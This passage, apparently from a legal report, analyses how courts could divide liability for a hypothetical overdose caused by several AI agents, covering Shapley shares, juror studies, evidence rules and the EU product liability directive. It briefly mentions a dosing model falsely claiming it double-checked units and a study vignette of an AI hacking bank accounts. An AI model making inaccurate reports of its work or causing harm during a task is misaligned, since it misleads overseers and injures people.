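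The Shapley value also depends on how the court counts the parties. If one company had supplied both the retrieval agent and the dosing model, it would pay half the loss, whereas the two separate suppliers pay a third between them. A supplier could therefore save £150,000 by putting its agents in separate subsidiaries. Under the scaled degrees, doing so would not change the total it pays.

Even Ferey and Dehez's two articles lead to different answers here. For successive injuries like Mrs Webb's, they call a division unobjectionable if no group of contributors pays less than the loss it would have caused without the others. In the dosing case, the old table and the failed check would together have caused the whole £900,000, so those two suppliers would have to pay all of it and the fine-tuner nothing. The same reasoning applies to the fine-tuner and the checking agent's supplier, so the retrieval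 agent's supplier would pay nothing either. The only unobjectionable division would therefore charge everything to the checking agent's supplier, which Ferey and Dehez say in their article on overdetermined cases "could hardly be considered fair".

They also argue that courts already use a weighted version of the Shapley value, with weights that reflect fault. *Webb* fits if the bank's weight is 0.25 and the trust's is 0.75. But with two parties, any division of the amputation damages can be matched by some pair of weights, so the fit is very weak evidence of how the judges reasoned. The useful part of the model is that it excludes the cost of the fall from the trust's share.

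None of these rules is designed mainly to deter. Ferey and Dehez note that the best incentives might require each wrongdoer to pay for all the harm it would have prevented by taking care. In *Webb*, the bank would pay £165,953 and the trust £112,008, which together are far more than Mrs Webb lost.

In practice, judges choose round percentages. The Law Gazette reports an English case in which a driver who had crossed to the wrong side of the road bore 75 per cent of the responsibility for a passenger's injuries, and the passenger's mother and aunt bore 25 per cent. If both sides' carelessness was necessary for the injuries, the Shapley value would have divided responsibility equally between them. An expert can use Shapley shares to show a judge what division follows from the causal facts alone, but the judge still has to take blame into account.

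The number of combinations is an obstacle for large groups of agents, as it was in the earlier tests of cause. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) presents a fast method for one type of network in which losses spread from party to party. The method may not work for agents whose errors interact in other ways.

### The synergy residual

Sometimes the more useful thing to know is whether any single party could have prevented the harm. HANSARD, the audit design by Sardianos and colleagues, includes a number for this, the synergy residual. Let v(all) be the reduction in the probability of harm from changing every component together, and v(i) the reduction from changing component i alone. Then:

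synergy residual = [v(all) − sum of v(i)] / v(all)

If the changes correct faults, fixing the check alone prevents the injury but fixing either upstream error alone does not, so the residual for the dosing case is (1 − 1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 0. In a pipeline with no checking agent, fixing either upstream error alone would not prevent the injury but fixing both would, so the residual is (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1.

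HANSARD itself removes agents instead of correcting them. As shown earlier, this reverses the result for all three components, so the residual becomes (1 − 1 − 1 − 0)/1 = −1. It stays at −1 in the pipeline without a checker, so the overdetermination can no longer be seen in the residual. Removing agents also changes the Shapley shares, which HANSARD reports alongside the residual. The checking agent's share falls from 2/3 to zero, and the other two pay half each.

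Sardianos and colleagues designed the residual to expose what they call attribution laundering, in which someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that no single agent makes a difference. A value near 1 would show a court that the harm would have happened even if any one of the defendants had not acted. That would be a good reason to apply the rules for causes that were each enough to produce the harm, or for material contribution. It could also support a claim that the company that assembled the system should have designed it differently.

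The measure can't set anyone's share of the damages. A value of 0 also doesn't mean that the but-for test works for everyone. In the dosing case, the value is 0 because one breach passes the test, but the other two suppliers still have their excuse. Sardianos and colleagues say that they have not calibrated the measure, and that nobody has studied how it behaves in systems like this one, where only some of the errors are redundant. A judge would learn more from the separate effects (1, 0 and 0) than from the single number.

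### How people divide responsibility

In many American trials, a jury sets the percentages. English negligence claims almost never have juries, but judges may share some of jurors' intuitions.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026) tested those intuitions on people in the UK and the US. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money, then rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. In the first of five studies, with 50 participants, the AI averaged 80 and the user 42. In the second, with about 160, the user averaged 82 and the AI 62 when the user ordered the hacking, while the user averaged 51 and the AI 80 when the AI chose that method.

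Later studies, also with about 160 participants each, added more parties to the story. Participants gave a careless developer high ratings, and adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. One study split the AI into a language model and an agentic tool. When the AI chose the method, this split halved the user's rating, from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. A lawyer in a multi-agent case could exploit this effect by presenting the system as more separate components, which might make a client look less responsible.

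The people in those experiments could blame the AI, but a court can't make an AI system pay. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a study of how people reassign that blame. In it, 199 American mock jurors each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a data loss. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They were then told that the AI could not bear fault, and divided it again.

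About 36 per cent of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case, which produced 97 usable verdicts. In 71 of these (73 per cent), some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of going entirely to the deployer. Part of that shift is rescaling, in which the other parties' shares grow in proportion. One juror began with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI, and ended with 12 for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user. Another began with the same figures but ended with 25 for the victim, 30 for the deployer and 45 for the user, so the deployer's share fell. In 26 of 95 verdicts (27 per cent), the victim or the user took on more than rescaling would explain.

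The 73 per cent figure matters only if the deployer should bear all of the AI's share, which the researchers treat as one possible view. The 27 per cent figure is more worrying because it suggests that some jurors blame an injured person more when they can no longer blame the AI.

In a third round, two-thirds of the jurors learned about a rule with a threshold, such as the 51 per cent rule for joint and several liability, and a calculator converted their percentages into money. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned about rules without one. Overall, learning about a threshold raised the chance of a finding on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none of the four rules had a clear effect by itself. One juror raised the deployer's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent and justified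 the change with an assumption the story did not support.

These results give only modest reassurance that jurors don't bend the facts to reach a preferred award. For contributory negligence, only 23 per cent of the verdicts began in the range that the researchers chose as a good test. The jurors also decided alone, without deliberating as a real jury would.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would help a victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. In 23 of the 97 verdicts, some blame shifted to the victim and none to the user.

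Neither study included several competing suppliers, so it is hard to say how a jury would divide the dosing loss. The formulas are unlikely to predict the division. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study of decisions by several agents in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments.

### Contracts between suppliers

Companies that build a system together often agree in advance who will bear the losses it causes. Their contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse another party, or a cap on what one party can recover from another. English courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, subject to rules against unfair exclusions of liability.

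Suppose the three suppliers have agreed that none will pay another more than £100,000 in contribution. The patient sues the checking agent's supplier, which pays £900,000. If the court adopts the Shapley shares, that supplier would normally recover £150,000 from each of the others and bear £600,000 itself. Under the agreement, it would recover only £200,000 in total and bear £700,000. An indemnity from the fine-tuner for any error in its model could shift much more of the loss to the fine-tuner, if it had the money or insurance to pay.

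The patient never signed the agreement, so it does not reduce the claim. If the patient sues the fine-tuner instead, the fine-tuner can't rely on the £100,000 cap and owes the full £900,000.

The European Union's product liability directive reaches a similar result. Companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, and they cannot limit by contract what they owe the injured person. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, however, a manufacturer can agree to restrict its right to recover from a small or very small company that made a software component. If the fine-tuner were such a company, the assembler of the dosing system might have to bear the cost of the unit error itself. The patient could still sue either of them if the dosing model had made the whole system defective.

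## Would a court admit this kind of evidence?

The patient would present replays, retrained models and traces through expert witnesses. Before an American jury hears an expert, the judge decides whether the evidence is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it. English civil judges usually sit without a jury, so they are more likely to admit doubtful evidence and give it little weight.

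### Rule 702 and Daubert

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, and the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. Furman (2026), writing as chair of the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule's text has included this standard of proof since 2023 because many courts had treated the requirements as affecting how much weight to give the testimony, not whether to admit it.

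Judges assess reliability using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects. The US Supreme Court listed five:

1. **Testing.** Can others test the method, and has anyone done so?
2. **Peer review.** Have other specialists examined it before or after publication?
3. **Error rate.** How often does it give a wrong answer?
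4. **Standards.** Do rules control how people use it?
5. **Acceptance.** Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

The list is flexible, so a method can fail one factor and still be admissible. Some states, including New York and Illinois, use the older *Frye* test, which is based only on general acceptance.

### The four methods

| Factor | Counterfactual replay | Failure attribution by a language model | Training data attribution | Causal tracing |
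|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yes, by rerunning the incident unchanged | Yes, on failures with a known cause | Yes, against real retraining | Partly, by changing the model |
| Peer review | A few recent papers | Many papers, mostly since 2025 | A large literature | A large literature, with strong criticism |
| Error rate | Only if the expert measures it | Yes, and it is high | Correlations and retrieval rates, but no rate of wrong findings of cause | None |
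| Measured on similar cases? | Possible on the system itself | No, mostly on web research and other benchmark tasks | Rarely, mostly on random removals or invented facts | No |
| Standards | None agreed | None, and benchmarks define the cause differently | None agreed | None agreed |
| Acceptance | For finding bugs | For deciding where to look | Retraining is accepted, approximations are disputed | As a research tool |

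Replay evidence is the most likely to be admitted, because an expert can measure its reliability on the system in dispute. If 100 unchanged reruns of the overdose all match the log, a judge has some reason to trust the rerun that uses the current table.

A language model's judgment about the log is the weakest of the four. Its error rate is known, but even the best methods identify the wrong step more often than the right one. Sardianos and colleagues would accept a narrative based only on correlations in a log as a source of hypotheses, but not as evidence.

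Whether a court admits evidence about training data depends largely on whether the expert retrained the model or only estimated the effect of retraining. Retraining is an ordinary controlled experiment. An expert who estimates the effect with an influence function has to defend an approximation that can miss most of the relevant documents when many of them repeat the same mistake.

Causal tracing has no known error rate because measuring one requires cases in which someone already knows the right answer. Researchers can create such cases for logs by planting an error, but nobody has a list of the true mechanisms inside a commercial language model. A judge might admit a trace that supports a retraining experiment and exclude the same trace offered alone.

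### Rulings on similar evidence

There is no leading English or American decision on whether any of these four methods is admissible. The closest rulings concern other software.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court considered testimony from an expert who had used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, to check a calculation of investment losses. The expert could not recall the prompt or explain how Copilot reached its answer. The judge entered the same question on three court computers and got three slightly different figures, between about $948,000 and $951,000. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing before a court admits it. An expert who asked a language model to name the faulty agent would face similar questions.

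*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) is more encouraging for complex software. A federal appeals court admitted the results of STRmix, a program that calculates how likely it is that a person contributed to a mixture of DNA. It did so even though the defendant's estimated share was 7 per cent and presidential science advisers had reported in 2016 that such methods were well supported only for shares of about 20 per cent or more. But STRmix had years of validation studies and published guidelines, which the methods in the table lack.

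### Average accuracy and one incident

A method's average accuracy may not show that it can identify the cause of a particular accident. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The US Supreme Court accepted that such inspections can be reasonable in general, but it asked whether this expert's approach could reliably determine why this tyre had failed. It upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony.

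Suppose a method finds the right cause in 900 of 1,000 test incidents:

| Type of incident | Incidents | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Two causes, each enough | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

An expert could truthfully testify that the method is 90 per cent accurate, even though it would usually be wrong in cases like the dosing case, which belongs in the second row of the table.

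In a better test, the expert plants known errors in 200 runs of a copy of the dosing system, including runs with both an old table and a unit error, and counts the runs in which the method identifies every planted error. If it succeeds in 190, its accuracy is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 91 to 97 per cent. The expert should report the result for the runs with two errors separately. The other side could still object that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

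### Whether it can cause harm and whether it did

In claims about drugs and chemicals, American courts often divide causation into two parts. General causation means that a substance can cause the disease, and specific causation means that it caused this claimant's disease. The claimant must prove both.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses of chemicals called PCBs. The claimant was an adult with lung cancer and a much smaller exposure. The US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the testimony and said that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. An expert who showed that mislabelled data cause unit errors in a small research model would leave a similar gap.

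In the dosing case, the expert can show general causation with the retraining comparison described earlier. Showing that the faulty orders caused this particular error is harder, because the expert needs the actual dosing model and the order from the incident, or a difference in error rates large enough to make any other explanation unlikely.

Medical experts often prove specific causation by listing the plausible causes of a disease and ruling out all but one. An expert could look for the cause of the unit error in the same way, by testing the base model on the order and rewording the request. The method is risky for the injury itself, because it works only when evidence for one cause is evidence against the others. The unit error and the old table were each enough to cause the overdose, but an expert might rule out the table because the unit error fully explains the overdose.

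### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI to reach an opinion, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. Suppose a hospital technician runs an audit program on the log and prints a report attributing fault to the fine-tuner. The technician can say how to run the program but not whether it is reliable.

Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to such output. Law360 reports that the original version covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Furman reports that most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and that they disagreed about whether the problem was already occurring.

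The committee's revised draft covers only AI. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and the other side would have to receive notice before trial. Only in exceptional circumstances could a court accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying draft note tells judges to consider, among other things:

- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand
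- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system and have access to it

The draft note says courts should usually find an AI process unreliable if nobody can explain how it reached its result. An expert could still establish its reliability by describing the training and showing a low error rate, but that would be difficult for a language model used to identify the cause of a failure. Replay is easier to defend because the dosing model is the object under test, like the car in a crash test. The expert has to show that the rerun accurately reproduces the original run, not that the dosing model is reliable.

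Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the body overseeing the committee also took no action in June and sent the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

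The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes another solution, which is to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) highly recommends this proposal. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them in order to prove that it was true. Furman's committee thinks the present rule probably does not apply to AI statements, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

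Bellin's proposal would probably affect the dosing log less than it first appears. The old table would not be hearsay, because the patient would offer it to prove that the retrieval agent sent it, not that its figures were right. The dosing model's sentence "I have double-checked the units" would be hearsay under the proposal if the fine-tuner offered it to prove that the model had checked the units.

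### The English approach

English civil courts have no equivalent of the *Daubert* list. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, which must be reasonably required to resolve the case. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish appeal, the UK Supreme Court said that an expert must draw on a reliable body of knowledge or experience. A judge could admit an expert's causal trace under these rules and still find that it proved very little.

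Logs are easier to admit. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, hearsay is generally admissible in civil cases, and a court can accept a business's records without further proof if an officer of the business certifies them.

English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that section, partly because it was burdensome, and the presumption applied instead.

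The Post Office scandal showed how much harm faulty computer evidence can do in court. UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in Post Office branches, in cases that relied on data from the Horizon accounting system. Most defendants had no access to the records that might have revealed a fault. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that Horizon's bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

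In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It also asked how to define computer evidence without including ordinary material such as text messages. The review covered criminal cases, so it would not directly change the rules for the patient's claim.

In the dosing case, the presumption could matter because the orchestrator's log shows that no alert came back. If a judge presumed that the orchestrator was working properly, the checking agent's supplier would need some evidence of a fault in the orchestrator, and the orchestrator's supplier might hold most of that evidence.

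The presumption is less useful for language models because a model can misread a unit without malfunctioning. A dosing model that makes 8 errors in 1,000 orders may be running as its developer built it. Proof that the computer was working properly would not show that its answer was right, so the court would need to know the model's error rate.

### Checking an analysis that is too expensive to repeat

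A party must generally challenge an expert's evidence on a material point while the expert can still answer, so a party who cannot afford to check an expert's work risks having to accept it. In *TUI v Griffiths* (2023), a holidaymaker's expert blamed hotel food for a stomach illness. The tour operator called no expert of its own and did not cross-examine the holidaymaker's expert, but attacked the report in closing arguments. The UK Supreme Court held that this was unfair and found for the holidaymaker.

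The other side could repeat many of the tests in the dosing case, such as retraining 40 models on a few thousand orders. Attribution across a large training set can be harder to repeat. One earlier project trained three million small image classifiers to calculate its attribution scores.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a way for someone with little computing power to check such scores. It calls the party that calculates the scores the prover and the party that checks them the verifier. As with the scores described earlier, the scores for any subset of the training data add up to a prediction for that subset.

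A verifier can train some models on random subsets of the data and measure the average squared error of the predictions, but this doesn't show whether better scores were possible. An error of 0.22 means little if better scores would have achieved 0.022. A developer that paid data suppliers according to their scores could calculate the right scores, halve them all and save half the money. The verifier therefore needs to know how close the scores are to the best possible ones, without calculating the best ones itself.

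#### The protocol

1. The verifier chooses many random subsets of the training data, with a random seed for each, and sends the list to the prover. The verifier secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The prover trains a model on every subset and returns all the models, together with the attribution scores.
3. The verifier retrains the secretly marked models and stops if any does not match.
4. The verifier trains some further models to measure the error of the prover's scores.
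5. The verifier uses the prover's models to estimate the lowest error that any set of scores could achieve, and accepts the scores if the two errors are close enough.

The fifth step uses an earlier method that compares models trained on overlapping subsets. This method measures how the models' similarity changes with the amount of overlap, which shows how much of the behaviour depends on combinations of examples. A simple sum of scores cannot predict that part of the behaviour.

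Suppose the verifier requests 1,000 models and secretly checks 100. A prover who falsified 50 of them would escape detection less than 1 per cent of the time. One who falsified five would escape about 59 per cent of the time, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that a small enough number of false models hardly changes the estimate.

#### The guarantee

The verifier chooses ε, the permitted gap between the scores' error and the best possible error, and δ, the permitted chance of failure. If both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts scores within that gap with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover cheats in any way, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier accepts scores outside the gap with probability at most δ.

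The number of models the verifier must train grows with 1/ε² but not with the size of the training set. Without the prover's help, it would grow with 1/ε³. Ignoring constant factors, a gap (ε) of 0.1 means about 100 models instead of 1,000, and a gap of 0.01 means 10,000 instead of a million.

#### The limits

The verifier still has to train complete models, which is realistic for fine-tuning the dosing model but not for pretraining a large language model. Training must also be nearly repeatable, or the parties must agree on a tolerance for small differences. An honest prover who used a rough approximation, such as an influence function, could fail the check.

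A more serious problem for a court is that even the best possible scores can give the wrong answer about causation. In the earlier example, companies A and B sold the fine-tuner the same faulty orders. If either batch alone always teaches the model the mistake, then across random subsets that include each batch half the time, the best scores predict that removing A's batch lowers the chance of a misreading by 50 percentage points. But removing it from the full training set changes nothing, because B's batch remains. The score is an average that includes subsets without B's batch, where the mistake depends on A's. It is a reasonable indication that A's data mattered, but it does not answer the but-for question.

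A verifier can use the same protocol to check claims about which components inside a model produced an answer. Each test involves running the model with some components set to a constant value, which takes far less computation than retraining it. The verifier would need access to the model's weights.

Finally, the protocol assumes that both parties have the right training set. If the fine-tuner corrected the 200 faulty orders before handing over the data, its scores could pass every check but describe a different model from the one used to treat the patient. A hash of the training set, recorded when the fine-tuner trained the dosing model, would expose the change.

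## What happens when the evidence is missing or the defendant holds it?

The patient's experts can check a supplier's analysis only if they have the model, data and logs behind it. In the dosing case, at least five companies hold parts of this evidence, and any of them may delete its records or replace its model before the patient finds a lawyer.

### Getting the evidence

Before trial, the parties exchange evidence in a process called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. In US federal courts, a party can demand anything relevant to a claim or defence, unless it is privileged or the request is out of proportion to the case. It can also subpoena companies outside the lawsuit. An English court can order a non-party to disclose documents only if they are likely to help the applicant's case or harm another party's, and if disclosure is necessary to decide the claim fairly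 or save costs.

In the largest dispute so far about AI logs, authors and news publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The patient should likewise ask for every entry in the checking agent's log around the time of the overdose, because a selection made by the supplier could hide the fact that an alert is missing.

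A company can rarely refuse disclosure just because the evidence is a trade secret, but the court can restrict who sees it. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in California, the parties agreed in 2024 that the authors' lawyers and experts could inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. Similar access would be enough to find 200 faulty orders, but not to retrain 40 models, so the patient would also have to ask for computing power.

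### Preserving the evidence

A court can order a company to stop deleting evidence while a case continues. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy, and its duty to keep saving new logs ended that September. Dosing logs contain medical records, so the suppliers could raise the same objection, but an order limited to one patient and one day would avoid most of the problem.

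The order should also cover the model. METR's investigators could not rerun the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved. A developer can withdraw a model without deleting it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so keeping a copy costs very little, even if running it for customers would be expensive.

American and English courts respond differently when evidence has been lost. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company's duty to preserve electronic records begins when it should expect litigation. If it then carelessly loses records that can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the disadvantage to the other side. But the judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling the jury to presume they were unfavourable. A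 supplier that deletes its logs after 30 days has not broken this rule if it had no reason to expect a claim until day 40.

English judges have more freedom. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a shipping company should have measured the noise its crew worked in but had not. The Court of Appeal said that in such a case a judge should view the claimant's evidence generously and the company's critically. This can help a claimant when a company never made a record it had a duty to make, but the claimant still needs some evidence.

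Sometimes an expert can recover records that the defendant says it doesn't have. *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in Florida in 2025, concerned a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but the claimants' expert recovered the data from the car's computer. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The patient could not do the same with a hosted checking agent if the only copy of its log were on the supplier's servers.

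### The EU directive's disclosure rule

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), withholding a record can change who wins. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that this date corrects the original text, which said 9 December. The directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification was a software update, so an older dosing system could come under the directive after a large enough change.

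Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. A court can protect trade secrets, for example by allowing only redacted documents or limiting who attends a hearing. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an easily understood form. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, such as using millions of log entries to produce a readable timeline of one overdose.

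This duty applies only to the parties to the case. The directive leaves disclosure by outsiders to national law, so a patient who sues only the assembler can't use Article 9 to obtain the checking agent's log from that agent's supplier. The patient therefore has a good reason to sue every supplier that holds important records, if there is a plausible claim against each.

### What the claimant must still show

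The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 allows a court to presume the defect or the causal link in certain situations, but never the damage:

| Situation | What the claimant must show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | A plausible claim, and the defendant's failure to disclose relevant evidence it had | Defect |
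| Broken safety rule | The product did not comply with a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| Obvious malfunction | The damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| Typical damage | A defect, and damage of the sort that such a defect usually causes | Causal link |
| Excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect, the causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these was too difficult to prove and is likely |

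The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

If a company withholds evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective, but not that the defect caused the damage. The claimant can then argue that the damage is typical of the defect, but this is hard when nobody knows what the defect was.

The last row matters most for AI. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that proof would be excessively difficult but does not have to prove the difficulty, so the patient would not need to commission a causal trace to show that tracing is hard.

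The directive doesn't say what probability counts as "likely". In Germany, a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, so even a moderate probability would be easier to show. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also implement the directive. Its courts already use the balance of probabilities, so this presumption would add little there if "likely" means more likely than not.

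Under the directive, the patient also does not have to prove, as a negligence claimant would, that a careful fine-tuner would have produced a model that read the units correctly. The patient has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

### The dosing case with a log missing

Suppose the hospital is in Germany, the system went on the market after 8 December 2026, and the checking agent's log is missing. The patient probably doesn't need the log for a claim against the assembler. A system that gives ten times the right dose has obviously malfunctioned, and a patient who stops breathing has suffered a typical effect of too much sedative. The assembler is liable for defective components it built in.

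If the assembler is insolvent, the patient has to show that the checking agent was defective and made the whole system defective. The result could depend on why the log is missing:

- **The supplier has it but refuses to disclose it.** The court presumes a defect. The injury is typical of a failed dose check, so the patient can ask the court to presume the causal link as well. The supplier could best rebut this by producing the log.
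- **The supplier deleted it before anyone asked.** The log was no longer at the supplier's disposal, so the supplier could argue that it disclosed everything it had. The patient would then have to rely on excessive difficulty and show that the agent probably failed.

In the second situation, general failure rates could help. Suppose the checking agent misses 50 dangerous orders in 1,000, and the orchestrator loses 1 alert in 1,000. Since no alert came back, the chance that the checking agent failed is about 98 per cent. If the agent misses only 1 order in 1,000, the chance falls to about 50 per cent, and the claim may depend on what "likely" means.

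The presumptions are less useful against the two upstream suppliers. The retrieval agent's supplier would try to rebut the causal link by proving that the unit error alone would have emptied the syringe. The directive does not define causation, so the court would need a national rule for causes that were each enough to produce the harm on their own.

That supplier would also have a weak argument that the old table was information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The directive covers digital services that a product needs to work, when the product's manufacturer controls them. One of its examples is the supply of traffic data to a navigation system, which closely resembles supplying tables to a dosing system. The manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that the product became unsafe only later, if it became unsafe because it lacked a safety update within the manufacturer's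 control. The data supplier has a better argument that its 4,000 orders were only information.

Several rules help the patient find someone to sue. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is also liable. If the patient can't identify any liable company in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A hospital or insurer that pays the patient may be able to take over the patient's claim, if national law or a contract allows it.

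### Which countries have adopted the directive?

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

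Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria published a draft in October but had no government bill before parliament by 4 December. In a state that is late in implementing the directive, a claimant generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, but this may not be enough to create a presumption.

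The national laws will also differ, although the directive mostly forbids stricter or weaker rules. Reed Smith finds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. According to the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Denmark's draft would let courts order a defendant to create new documents from existing information. Finland's would let courts control only how a defendant presents existing evidence, and would not allow fines for refusal. A Finnish claimant whose opponent refuses would therefore depend heavily on the presumption of defect.

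### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product liability directive does not cover every kind of loss. Discrimination and purely financial losses, for example, do not lead to liability under it by themselves. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault, which would have required a court to presume a causal link if:

1. the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, or the court presumed this because the defendant had disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence
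2. it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one
3. the claimant proved that the output, or the lack of one, led to the damage

The presumption would have covered only the link between the fault and the output. For high-risk systems, it would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would have applied only if the court found that proof would be excessively difficult.

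This would have suited the claim against the fine-tuner. If the training set had disappeared, the patient could have proved that the fine-tuner did not check the sample orders, and the court could have presumed that the failure led to the unit error. The patient would still have had to prove that the unit error caused the injury, so the fine-tuner could have pointed to the old table.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and does not give an injured person a general right to compensation.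 In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left, including how to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

### Proposals in the United States

American claimants still rely mainly on state law. Many states have a malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect if the accident would not ordinarily happen without one and the evidence rules out other causes. The doctrine resembles the EU's presumptions, but it applies only if the AI system counts as a product, and states have not settled whether software does. California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming the AI's autonomy but does not create a presumption of causation.

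Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

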